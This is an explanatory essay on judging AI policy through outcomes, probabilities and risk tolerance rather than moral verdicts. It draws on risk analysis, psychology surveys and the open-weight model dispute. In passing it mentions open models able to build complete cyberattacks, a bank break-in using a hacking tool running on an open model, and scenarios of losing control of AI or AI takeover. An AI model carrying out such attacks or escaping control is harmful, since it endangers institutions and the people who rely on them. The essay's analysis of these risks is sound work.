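# Assessing AI by outcomes, probabilities and risk tolerance, or by judging it good or bad

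## Two ways of assessing AI

People who argue about artificial intelligence (AI) policy reach their positions in two main ways. Many use outcome analysis, in which they ask what could happen if a company or government took some step, how likely each result is, and how much danger the people affected would accept for the benefit. Others first judge AI, one of its developers or a principle such as open source to be good or bad overall, and derive the policy from that. For outcome analysis, writers on AI policy have borrowed a definition of risk from engineers who studied accidents, and methods for choosing under uncertainty from economists and philosophers.

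### One question, answered twice

Suppose a company has trained a new model and must decide whether to release it. Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI developers, face this decision now. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources and reported a widening gap between the power of AI and human control over it.

One person who judges AI to be good or bad might say that a company should keep a model private because AI is a menace, while another might say that the company should publish it because knowledge ought to be free. Neither answer depends on what the model can do, so both would stay the same for later models.

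Someone who answers by outcomes has to ask more questions first, starting with what "release" means. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and users reach the model through a website, an app or a programming interface. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Newsroom America reports in *MIT Technology Review Examines Debate Over Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) that businesses and researchers like such models because they can run and retrain them on their own machines, usually for less money. But developers cannot screen requests to a downloaded copy or recall it, whereas Anthropic screens requests to its closed models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut an account.

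The AI company Thinking Machines argued largely from outcomes when it released the weights of two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes internal tests for dangerous knowledge and misuse, trials by four outside organisations, and an experiment in which the company retrained the models to bring out their worst capabilities. The company concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models posed. This is a claim about marginal risk, the extra risk an action adds compared with a stated alternative. The company was judging its own product, and it values openness, calling safe open-weight models public goods. But it committed to the most open option that the evidence supports, so worse test results should have led to a narrower release.

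Both kinds of argument often appear in the same dispute. In July 2026 some critics accused Anthropic of wanting to ban open-weight models to protect its business. Its chief executive denied in *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei 2026) that the company had ever advocated a ban, and added that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. The accusation is about Anthropic's motive, while testers can check each model for the dangerous capabilities mentioned in the reply, although a developer's motives may also affect how far to trust its tests.

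A similar contrast appears in older arguments about regulation. In *Some Costs & Benefits of Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2021), the legal scholar Sunstein, who once ran the White House office that reviews federal rules, describes "expressivism" as the habit of acting to express abstract values without finding out whether the action would do good or harm. He thinks "Which side are you on?" is an unhelpful question to ask about a rule.

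### The three questions in a risk

"Risk" has several technical meanings, and outcome analysis needs one that keeps its ingredients apart. The risk analysts Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, supplied it. To analyse the risk of a course of action, they wrote, is to answer three questions:

- What can happen?
- How likely is it to happen?
- If it does happen, what are the consequences?

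Each answer to the opening question is a scenario (*s*) with a probability (*p*) and an amount of damage (*x*). Each line of the analysis is a triplet (*s*, *p*, *x*), and the risk is the whole set of triplets. Doing nothing is also a course of action, so it needs its own set.

Kaplan and Garrick also separate risk from hazard. A hazard is a source of danger, and risk includes the chance that the source will do harm. The ocean is a hazard, but crossing it is much riskier in a rowboat than on the *Queen Elizabeth*. Similarly, "AI is dangerous" may be a true statement about a hazard, but it doesn't specify how much risk a particular release would carry with particular safeguards. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that a model's capabilities are sources of risk, and that a capability test score cannot replace an estimate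 of harm.

The numbers in this small analysis of the release decision are invented. Consequences are net gains or losses to society, in millions of dollars.

| What can happen | Open weights: probability | Open weights: consequence | Closed access: probability | Closed access: consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 90% | +1,000 | 95% | +600 |
| A wave of fraud | 9% | −1,000 | 4.9% | −1,000 |
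| A cyberattack that shuts hospitals | 1% | −20,000 | 0.1% | −20,000 |

### Expected value and the worst case

The most common way to summarize such a table is expected value, the average of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. For open weights it is 900 − 90 − 200, or a gain of $610 million. For closed access it is 570 − 49 − 20, or a gain of $501 million. So on average, society does better if the company releases the weights.

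Many disciplines use "risk" to mean the expected value of the harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), that usage entered risk analysis with an American study of reactor safety in 1975. Kaplan and Garrick thought it misleading. A 1% chance of losing $20 billion and a 20% chance of losing $1 billion have the same expected loss, $200 million, but few people would consider them equivalent. "A single number is not a big enough concept", they wrote, and they preferred a curve showing the probability of losing at least a given amount. In the invented case, the chance of losing $1 billion or more is 10% with open weights and 5% with closed access. For a loss of $20 billion, the figures are 1% and 0.1%. The ratio between the options rises from two to ten as the losses get worse, which the averages don't show.

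The difference matters to anyone who gives extra weight to the worst cases. If a cautious person counts the hospital attack at twice its dollar cost, open weights score 410 (900 − 90 − 400) and closed access scores 481 (570 − 49 − 40), which reverses the ranking. The same happens for any multiplier above about 1.6.

Decision theorists usually handle this by replacing dollars with utility, a number for how much each outcome matters to the person choosing, and then averaging the utilities. Doubling the weight of the attack is a crude version of this. Theorists dispute whether a utility scale can represent every reasonable kind of caution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists risk aversion among four major challenges to this approach.

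### Facts first, preferences afterwards

The cautious person in the example changed a weight but not the probabilities. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, recommends this separation. A risk analysis should rest on facts and be independent of the decision maker's preferences, including their attitude to risk, which enter afterwards, when the decision is made. She adds that "there is no right or wrong risk attitude", so the analyst has no grounds to correct a decision maker for being too timid or too bold.

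An analyst who dreads the hospital attack could break the rule by writing 2% in the table where the evidence supports 1%. This would reverse the ranking, just as doubling the weight did. But readers could no longer tell whether the analyst had found new evidence or was just frightened, and a cautious official who then doubled the weight would count the same fear twice.

An analysis is neutral in this sense when the decision maker's preferences have not shaped its estimates. A neutral analysis can still be wrong, and someone still has to choose which harms it lists. *Beyond the Triplet* (Troxell, Pinkowitz and Paglioni, 2026) treats such choices as political.

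Touzet and colleagues divide the work on AI in much the same way. They explain how to build scenarios and estimate likelihood and harm, but deliberately leave policymakers to decide how much risk is acceptable. In one arrangement they sketch, developers model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with a risk threshold, a stated level of risk above which an activity may not go ahead. Paté-Cornell gives an example of such a figure from public health, where the US Environmental Protection Agency aims to keep each person's chance of a cancer caused by environmental pollutants below one in a million.

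Risk tolerance is how much chance of a given harm a person or society will accept for a given benefit. This attitude might justify a threshold, which is a public rule. The definition includes the benefit because, as Kaplan and Garrick put it, no risk is acceptable in isolation. A sensible person takes a risk only for its benefit, and refuses even a small risk if the same benefit is available more safely. This is a problem for fixed thresholds, because a limit that suits a trivial product may be far too strict for a valuable medicine. Finding out how much risk people actually tolerate requires separate evidence.

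### Two pairs of people

Two people can give the same verdict on AI and still want different policies. Amara and Ben both call AI good, and both accept the figures in the invented table. Amara goes by the average and wants the company to release the weights, while Ben counts the hospital attack double and wants closed access.

If the chance of fraud and everything about closed access stay the same, Amara favours open weights until the chance of an attack after an open release reaches about 1.5%, and Ben until it reaches about 0.8%. They disagree only because the estimate of 1% falls between these limits, so asking them again whether AI is good would not settle the disagreement. If better tests lowered the estimate to 0.5%, both would favour release, and if they raised it to 2%, neither would, even though their tolerance for risk had not changed.

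Carla thinks AI will leave the world far richer, while Dev thinks it will do more harm than good and wishes nobody had built it. A legislature proposes that developers pass an independent safety test before any open release. If the test cost $50 million and cut the chance of the hospital attack from 1% to 0.4%, the expected saving would be 0.6% of $20 billion, or $120 million. The rule would gain $70 million on average, so both of them would support it. Carla's large positive total for AI and Dev's large negative one don't affect the comparison, because each total is counted equally with and without the test.

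They cancel only if the rule leaves the amount of AI in the world roughly unchanged. If the test delays new models, Carla will count the delay as a cost, and Dev may count it as a bonus. She will still back the rule as long as she estimates the cost of delay at less than $70 million. If the proposal were to stop AI development altogether, nothing would cancel, and the two of them would need to argue about an overall estimate of AI's benefits and harms.

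Some Americans hold views like Carla's and Dev's. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 53% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expected more good than harm. Yet 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Since only 14% did not express support, at least 20% of adults (34 minus 14) must have both expected more good than harm and supported the standards. The question about harm covered people's own daily lives rather than AI as a whole, but it is close enough to show that optimists and pessimists can want the same rule.

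### What supporters claim for the approach

The examples favour outcome analysis because their numbers were invented to be clear. Its supporters make larger claims, which need testing on real disputes.

One argument for assessing AI by outcomes, probabilities and risk tolerance is that it shows where people disagree. Kaplan and Garrick wrote that their framework had greatly diminished confusion and controversy, "in the courtroom and elsewhere", but they based this on their experience and offered no measurements. Sunstein goes further in *The Cost-Benefit Revolution*, arguing that major policy disagreements are really about facts, not values. Amara and Ben are a small counterexample, since they agree on every fact and still reach different conclusions. It is more plausible that a shared table of outcomes and probabilities would help them discover that their disagreement isn't about facts.

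Supporters also say that the approach permits trade-offs. Paté-Cornell argues that an official with estimates can ask how much another day or another million dollars would reduce risk, and can stop spending where the reduction would be almost nothing. Calling AI "dangerous" doesn't help with that decision. The calculations are only as reliable as the measure of harm, and Sunstein himself treats money as an imperfect proxy for people's welfare.

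These writers give the best evidence for a third claim, that numbers let people compare risks they would otherwise rank by impression. Paté-Cornell describes a study of anaesthesia accidents, prompted by hospitals' worry about anaesthetists who abused drugs or alcohol. In her analysis, that abuse was not a major contributor to patients' risk, and routine distraction and incompetence mattered more. Formal recertification cut the estimated risk by 23 to 29%, regular simulator training by 16%, better supervision of trainees by 14%, and limits on time on duty by 6%. A hospital that acted on which conduct seemed worst would have focused on drug and alcohol abuse instead of these larger sources of risk.

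But the risks of anaesthesia are easier to estimate than those of advanced AI. Severe accidents occur in about one operation in 10,000, and the researchers had statistics on both the accidents and the events that triggered them. Nobody has such a record for advanced AI. Touzet and colleagues say the field has marked epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty due to lack of knowledge rather than chance. They attribute it partly to the shortage of historical data and partly to how little developers understand about the inner workings of their own models.

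## How moral verdicts affect beliefs about risk

Paté-Cornell advises estimating the facts first and bringing in preferences afterwards, which requires people to keep the two apart. Psychologists have evidence that people often don't. Those who like a technology tend to judge it both safer and more useful than those who dislike it do, and advanced AI has no long accident record that might correct these judgments. Other researchers have found that most people who oppose AI say they would still oppose it even if it proved beneficial. This finding doesn't show that they misjudge the risks, because someone can reject a technology whatever its benefits and still have accurate beliefs about its risks.

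### The affect heuristic

In psychology, affect is a feeling that something is good or bad, and a heuristic is a mental shortcut. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) proposed that people judge the risk of nuclear power by consulting their overall feeling about it, because this is easier than weighing evidence. They use the same feeling to judge its benefits, so people who like nuclear power call it safe and useful, and people who dislike it call it dangerous and useless.

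Riskier activities probably do tend to have greater benefits, since societies tend to forbid things that are dangerous and useless. Yet surveys going back to 1978 had found that the more benefit people saw in a hazard, the less risk they saw in it. In 1994 Alhakami and Slovic linked this pattern to how much each person liked the activity. They couldn't rule out that people asked to rate only the risk had instead subtracted the benefit and reported the net result.

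Finucane and colleagues tried to tell the explanations apart by hurrying people, so that they would have less time to calculate and would rely more on feeling. They had 54 psychology students rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, including bicycles, pesticides and nuclear power plants. About half the students had roughly five seconds for each rating. For each item, the researchers calculated the correlation between risk and benefit ratings, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is no relationship. The average was −0.37 for the hurried students and −0.12 for the others. This fits the affect heuristic, but the sample was small, and when the researchers calculated a correlation for each student instead, the difference between the groups was only of borderline statistical significance.

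In their other experiment, which is more important for outcome analysis, they gave people information about only the risk or only the benefit of a technology and measured how the other judgement changed. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated this experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. The participants rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short text about each, and rated them again. One text explained that natural gas is of limited use because it can't replace electricity for lighting or refrigeration.

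| What the text emphasized | Predicted effect on the other judgement | Result of the replication |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | Benefit looks lower | As predicted |
| Low risk | Benefit looks higher | As predicted |
| High benefit | Risk looks lower | As predicted |
| Low benefit | Risk looks higher | No change |

So people who read that a technology was useful came to think it was safer. In the invented release decision, an analyst would be doing the same if they lowered the estimated chance of a hospital attack only because they heard that open weights save businesses more money than expected.

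It is less clear that feelings cause the effect. Efendic and colleagues point out that neither the original experiment nor their own showed this, and that a more cognitive explanation remains plausible. For example, a reader might infer that such a useful industry must have attracted good engineers and strict inspectors. It is also reasonable to guess that a moral verdict affects estimates of risk in the same way, but the experiments tested only the effect of favourable and unfavourable descriptions, and the researchers did not ask anyone for a moral verdict.

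### Experts and the public

Expertise does not seem to remove the pattern. *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* (Petrova, 2026) describes a survey in which the communication researcher Philipp Brauner and colleagues compared 119 academic AI experts with 1,110 members of the German public. Each person rated a random selection of 71 scenarios for the next decade, from AI tutoring students to machines destroying humanity. They estimated how likely, risky and beneficial each scenario was, and said how they felt about it overall. In both groups, higher perceived risk went with lower perceived benefit.

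This is weaker evidence of a mental shortcut than the experiments, because some of the scenarios really are both riskier and less beneficial than others. Anyone who rates the destruction of humanity as high in risk and low in benefit adds to the inverse relationship between the two ratings without making a mistake. Efendic and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the technology the same and changing only the text.

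The experts also expected lower personal risks and greater benefits than the public did. Perceived benefits influenced the experts' overall evaluations about three times as strongly as perceived risks did, while risks influenced the public's evaluations much more than the experts'. This difference in weighting could reflect different risk tolerance. But the lower risk estimates are factual claims, which the experts may have made because they understand the systems better or because they like their own field. Brauner and colleagues collected their data in early 2023, so both groups were judging much weaker systems than today's.

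### Opponents who would not change their minds

A moral conviction is an attitude someone holds as a matter of right and wrong, and it may not change with the consequences. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint by the psychologist Victória Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, is the fullest study of such convictions about AI. It combines an analysis of news headlines, several surveys and a behavioural test.

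The headlines came from a large collection of American media texts from 2018 to 2024. There were 69,890 of them, according to a coauthor's summary reprinted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution as *The moralization of artificial intelligence*. The researchers found about as much moral language in headlines about AI as in those about genetically modified food and vaccines, two technologies with well-known moral opponents. Moral language about AI rose most sharply within weeks of ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Headlines reflect how journalists write, though, and readers may not share their tone.

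The researchers surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI, including art, legal tools and romantic companions. Most participants did not oppose AI, and the share who opposed it outright ranged from 6% to 44%. But most of the opponents gave answers that suggest a moral conviction. They said that their view would not change if AI proved beneficial, and that AI would be wrong no matter how much it was used or where.

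The researchers also found that a single underlying factor best accounted for how people moralized different uses of AI. Someone who objected morally to AI art was also likely to object morally to AI in the courts. In the preprint, they interpret this as a general moral sentiment about AI rather than a separate weighing of risks and benefits in each case. That is plausible, but a general factual belief could produce the same pattern. For example, someone who thinks that AI companies routinely lie about their products has a reason to distrust all of those products.

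Participants with strong moral objections usually gave practical reasons for them. In a summary, the coauthor treats such reasons as rationalizations and writes that, when an opponent's arguments keep dissolving under scrutiny, "you're probably not watching someone think. You're watching someone feel." Some opponents may well be rationalizing, but people often object to the same thing on both moral and practical grounds. Many opponents of torture, for example, think both that it is wrong and that it produces bad information, and they could keep the moral objection if the practical one failed.

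The behavioural test used a grading task in which AI would have helped the participants. The researchers invited people back 75 days after one survey and 573 days after another, and those who had moralized AI more were less willing to use it. An increase of one standard deviation in the earlier score, a moderately large difference between people, was associated with a 42% decrease in use. This is good evidence that the survey answers were sincere, since people gave up the AI's help to act on them. But the result cannot distinguish a mistaken fear of AI from a considered objection, because either would lead someone to avoid it.

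The preprint became more cautious over successive versions. The second version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* had only two studies, with no headlines and no grading task. It reported that most opponents disregarded risks and benefits in three of the four uses it covered, and it took the single factor as support for the idea that moral attitudes come first and rationalizations later. By the fifth version, the results summary said that most participants did not oppose using AI. The later four-study version describes resistance to AI as "partly moral in nature", and its abstract no longer says whether the moral attitude or the reasoning came first. This change is sensible, because finding that answers go together doesn't show which came first.

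### Objections other than risk and benefit

While the moralization surveys concentrate on opponents, *Public acceptance of various ways to use and treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2026) examines what makes some uses of AI more acceptable than others to the public as a whole. Each of 589 Americans read descriptions of 12 uses from a set of 100. They ticked whether each use was risky, benefited someone, was dishonest, was unnatural or reduced accountability, and then rated its acceptability from 1 to 7. Thanking an AI assistant scored highest, at 6.01, and letting an AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons scored lowest, at 1.31.

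The five qualities together predicted 91.4% of the variation in average acceptability between uses, using a model that predicted each use from data on the other 99. Risk and benefit alone predicted 69.6%. Most of the variation therefore follows what people think about outcomes, but a substantial part doesn't follow their ratings of risk and benefit.

At least part of that remainder is concern about consequences rather than principle. Reduced accountability is partly a worry about consequences, because fewer people will try to correct a system's mistakes if nobody has to answer for them. Dishonest uses often harm the people they deceive. Unnaturalness is the hardest of the five concerns to express as an outcome, and people who object on that ground are the most likely to find an outcome analysis unsatisfying.

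The very high figure also needs some care because it describes averages for each use, which smooth out differences between individuals. In addition, people who had already decided a use was unacceptable may have ticked the bad qualities to match. Eriksson and colleagues checked for this by splitting each use's participants into those who accepted it and those who rejected it, and giving the two groups' perceptions equal weight. The five qualities then predicted 46.6% of the variation. Perceptions still mattered after this correction, but part of the original figure may have come from people adjusting their perceptions to fit their verdicts.

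In the same check, accepters and rejecters largely agreed about which uses were riskier, with a correlation of 0.69 between their risk ratings. Their benefit ratings had a correlation of only 0.20. If a similar gap exists in policy disputes, people who want a shared table of outcomes may have more trouble agreeing on the benefits than on the risks.

### Autonomous weapons

Weapons that select and attack targets without human control are a good test of how moral verdicts affect beliefs about risk, because many people object to them on principle. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, in January 2026. They measured principled opposition by asking, for example, whether people agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. They deliberately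 left out opposition that depends on consequences, such as how many civilians the weapons would kill.

Participants then judged six military uses of AI, from satellite image analysis to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. This autonomous system was the least popular use in every country. Yet principled opposition had almost no relationship with support for the six uses overall. Its standardized coefficient, which puts different attitudes on a common scale, was −0.02. The coefficient for the autonomous system alone was −0.17.

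A person can hold an absolute principle about one use of AI without having a verdict on AI as a whole. Most of these respondents seem to have recognized that an objection to machines that kill on their own is no reason to object to satellite analysis. This is why the result only appears to conflict with the single general factor in the moralization surveys.

The researchers also found, unexpectedly, that people who saw more danger in AI for society were slightly more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some respondents may fear falling behind rival armies, or that some regard AI as powerful and therefore expect both large benefits and large risks. Their survey can't show which explanation is right, but neither fits a simple account in which a bad feeling about AI both raises perceived risk and lowers support.

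*Morally opposed?* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2026) is the better source on opposition that does depend on consequences. It classifies people's attitudes to autonomous weapons by whether they are moral convictions and by whether they are based on what the weapons are or what they do. This gives four kinds of reasoning, one of which is a moral conviction about outcomes. For example, someone may think it gravely wrong to use a weapon that kills many civilians, but drop the objection if the weapon turns out to kill fewer than soldiers do. In two American surveys, Horowitz and Maxey found that moral conviction was common, that opponents had varied reasons, and that some attitudes depended on outcomes, above all on the protection of civilians.

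Opinion on autonomous weapons can also respond to information about risk. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, from the peace research centre PRC Prague, describes an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target had similar effects in all four countries, but whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. So moral language in a dispute about AI is a poor guide to whether evidence could change anyone's mind.

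### Bias or principle

Suppose a government proposes to let an AI system sentence criminals, and Elena and Farid both say they would oppose it even if it proved fairer than human judges. Elena thinks a defendant has a right to have a human decide the sentence. She reads the system's test results, accepts that it makes fewer errors, and still opposes it. Farid reads the same results and insists that the error rates must be false, because a machine that does something so wrong could not do it well.

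Farid and Elena would give the same answer in a survey, but only Farid has let a verdict change his beliefs about risk. An analyst could use Elena's estimates unchanged in an outcome analysis, but she doesn't think they should settle the question. Some philosophers defend moral limits of this kind, which hold whatever the outcome. A third person might give the same answer because they don't believe the hypothetical. Companies have often promised that a product is safe, so a respondent who hears "suppose it proved beneficial" may answer about the promise they expect to hear in real life.

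Researchers could tell Elena from Farid by asking each to estimate the error rate before and after seeing the trials. The main results on moralization concern people's attitudes and their use of AI, not changes in such estimates, so they don't show how many opponents resemble Elena and how many resemble Farid. In a later paper, *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026), the preprint's lead author, Oldemburgo de Mello, accepts that an absolute moral objection to AI could be reasonable, then asks whether it is, given the facts about AI and about how people come to moralize things.

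A newer experiment relies somewhat less on hypothetical answers. In *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, Chan and Kurtis (2026) registered a plan to survey about 1,500 Americans on AI judges or autonomous weapons, with or without human oversight. Participants who reject the AI system hear of increasingly large improvements over the human one, from 1% to 100%, on measures such as performance, equal treatment and cost. The researchers count anyone who refuses at every level on every measure as a "never-switcher".

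Participants can also change a $100 donation to a group that campaigns against such uses of AI. One participant, chosen at random, has their choice carried out. That person would earn a bonus of 75 cents for leaving the donation alone, 50 cents for raising or lowering it by $50, and nothing for cancelling or doubling it. The bonus is small, but acting on a strong view means losing it. Chan and Kurtis also ask about human dignity and accountability, and the answers may help show why people refuse. A never-switcher who gives up the bonus could still be either Elena or Farid.

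### Whether enthusiasts do the same

The affect heuristic can apply to a technology's supporters as well as its opponents. In the replication, the evidence was better for the effect of enthusiasm. Praising a technology's benefits made it look safer, but casting doubt on its benefits did not make it look more dangerous.

Surveys about AI contain similar hints. Eriksson and colleagues found that people who had experience of a particular use generally saw more benefit and less risk in it. They may have learned from experience that it was safe, or they may have tried it because they already liked it. In the nine-country study, the strongest predictor of support for the autonomous weapon was the belief that AI benefits society (coefficient 0.74). The study measured that belief with statements about economic growth, government planning, political parties' communication with voters and threats to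 humanity, none of which is about whether a machine can tell a soldier from a civilian. Some respondents may have reasoned that a technology that works well elsewhere will work well in war, but others may have let their general approval of AI influence their answer to a question that needed separate evidence.

None of these results shows that enthusiasts would keep their view whatever the consequences. None of the studies reports whether supporters would still favour AI if it proved harmful, although the moralization surveys asked opponents the equivalent question about benefits. Chan and Kurtis plan to measure how much loss on one scale people will accept for a gain on another, which comes close, but they list no category for people who would support the AI system however badly it performed. They could add one by running their sequence in reverse, with an AI judge that makes 1% more errors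 than a human, then 5%, then 10%, until the supporter withdraws support or the sequence ends.

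## Specifying outcomes and alternatives: the dispute over open-weight models

In July 2026 much of the US technology industry declared open-weight models good for the country. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and 22 other organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter urging policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on such models. It had 235 signatories by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traced the campaign to Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that nearly matched the best American systems at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration had considered acting against open models.

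The signatories expect open weights to lower prices, increase competition and help defenders against hackers. They also admit that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them. A reader could accept all this and still not know whether a particular company should publish a particular model.

### From openness in general to one release

Open-weight models vary widely. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) found that, among the ten most downloaded text generators on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, some were about 400 times larger than others. Size is only a rough guide to what a model can do, but with a range this wide there is little reason to expect a single judgment to fit all ten.

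How a developer releases a model also matters. The developer can remove dangerous material from the training data, give vetted researchers access first, or attach a licence, though licences are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues mention that Meta's licence prohibited military use, but its models allegedly ended up in Chinese military projects.

An analyst also needs an alternative to compare the release with, such as selling access through a website or publishing a smaller model. The analyst has to choose a time period for the comparison, because copies of the weights will circulate for years. The analyst also has to list the people affected, because those who benefit, such as a small firm that saves money on software, are rarely those who are harmed, such as a hospital that hackers attack.

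The question "is open source good?" might become whether publishing a particular model's weights would do more good over the next five years than selling access to it, counting both the firms that would use the model and the people criminals might attack with it. That question is still hard, but evidence about the model can help answer it.

### What counts as one event

Even a precise question can leave it unclear what a probability refers to. The European Union's main AI law defines risk as a combination of the probability and the severity of harm, but *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) points out that the law doesn't specify which event's probability a company should report. A weather forecast can be ambiguous in the same way. A 40% chance of rain could mean that it rains at some point on 40% of similar days, or that it will rain for about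 40% of today, in which case rain at some point is almost certain.

For an AI system, the event could be harm in one interaction or harm in at least one interaction during a year. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb, the home rental company, uses Chinese models in about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Suppose, for illustration, that each exchange had a one in 100 million chance of causing some serious harm. If *p* is that chance and *n* is the number of exchanges, the chance of at least one such harm is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, provided the exchanges are independent. With 29.2 million exchanges a year, that chance is about 25%. The company could truthfully report the risk as 0.000001% per exchange or about 25% per year.

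Gasiola and colleagues use the term "risk hacking" for choosing whichever interpretation suits the company. They recommend asking for estimates under several interpretations. In the example, the expected number of harms is 0.29 a year however the company defines the event, so risk hacking works only if someone compares a figure for one exchange with an annual limit.

For open-weight models, *n* is usually unknown. Sales figures would not show Airbnb's use, for example, because it had paid the Chinese developers nothing. Nobody can recall the weights, so the most useful event to assess is harm at any time while copies circulate, though its probability is harder to estimate than that of harm in one conversation.

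Gasiola and colleagues share Kaplan and Garrick's worry that an average can hide a rare disaster. They think the EU law implies a "severity-first" approach, in which an official first decides which harms would be grave enough to matter and only then estimates their probabilities. Such an official would study a model's help with biological weapons before its help with spam, even though spam is far more likely.

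### Marginal risk in six steps

A fraudster who writes a convincing email with an open-weight model might otherwise have used a closed model or written it unaided. Counting every such email as a cost of open release would exaggerate the cost. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, therefore proposed measuring marginal risk, using six steps that they adapted from computer security:

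1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much risk exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without open models, such as spam filters and laws.
4. Look for evidence of how much risk open models add to this.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They tried the steps on two kinds of misuse, with opposite results.

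| Step | Finding flaws in software automatically | Making sexual images of people without their consent |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Lone hackers, small groups and states look for a way in | Individuals and online groups target acquaintances and public figures |
| Existing risk | Attackers already have automated tools and need only one flaw | Photoshop and face-swapping software already exist |
| Existing defences | Defenders run the same tools and pay people who report flaws | Platforms can remove images, but the software runs on home computers |
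| Evidence of added risk | No known case of criminals succeeding with open models | Non-experts can use models tuned to depict a specific person, and there are real victims |
| Ease of defence | Models also help defenders | Nobody can withdraw the general models, but authorities can pursue specially tuned ones |
| Main assumption | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | People will go on misusing the models already released |
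| Marginal risk in 2024 | Low | Considerable |

Nobody can recall the weights in either case, so a general verdict on open models would have treated the two alike.

Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. They added that this didn't make the studies wrong, but meant that the studies could not, on their own, show an increase in risk. One co-author presented the work in the Open Source Initiative's *New risk assessment framework offers clarity for open AI models*, hoping it would move the debate away from "hypothetical, future scenarios". That hope is reasonable for harms that have happened before, but a lack of evidence that open models add risk doesn't show that they add none.

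The low rating for software flaws also did not last long. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of the US House Homeland Security Committee and a partner House committee published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). According to the report, an American developer found that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks on its own, at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The chairs also cite press reports that someone broke into several large South Korean banks using a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer.

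The Zhipu finding weakens the 2024 assumption that defenders will continue to have better tools than attackers. The bank break-ins are evidence that criminals now use open models. But to measure the marginal risk, investigators would also need to know whether the attacker could have succeeded with older software or a closed model.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't settle whether to release a model. It doesn't provide a method for weighing benefits against risks, account for dangers nobody has thought of, or cover scenarios in which AI takes over, all of which an outcome analysis would need to do.

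### Choosing what to compare with

A developer can make a model's marginal risk look large or small by changing the baseline against which it compares the release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that developers use inconsistent baselines. Some compare a model with human performance or an earlier state of the world, while others compare it with their own previous model or a competitor's.

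Some warn that shifting baselines may create a "boiling frog" problem, in which total risk grows without anyone noticing. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is 1%, and each new release raises it by a tenth of its current level. Every developer can say that its model adds little to what is already available, yet after ten releases the chance is 2.6%. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes judging each open release against the last one as a slippery slope.

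European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but they don't allow a new system to add any risk, so repeated comparisons can't add up to a large increase. AI developers have set themselves looser rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marked down Google DeepMind's framework partly because it lets the company justify a release by its marginal risk relative to competitors. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes how this could lead each company to behave recklessly, partly because it expects the others to.

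The same paper recommends stating the increase in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

The right baseline depends on who is deciding. A single company can't withdraw its rivals' models, so it has reason to ask what its own release would add to them. A government considering a general rule should compare a world in which all developers may publish such models with one in which none may. Anthropic used the single-company comparison in June 2026, when the US government restricted two of its closed models. The Next Web reports that the company called the order disproportionate, partly because other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already offered the same capability. That is a fair objection to an order against one company, but if every company could use it against a general rule, no rule would ever seem worthwhile.

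*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates the risk without language models from historical frequencies, then adds the models' effect. This works for fraud, which existed before AI, but not for harms such as losing control of an AI system, which have no natural baseline.

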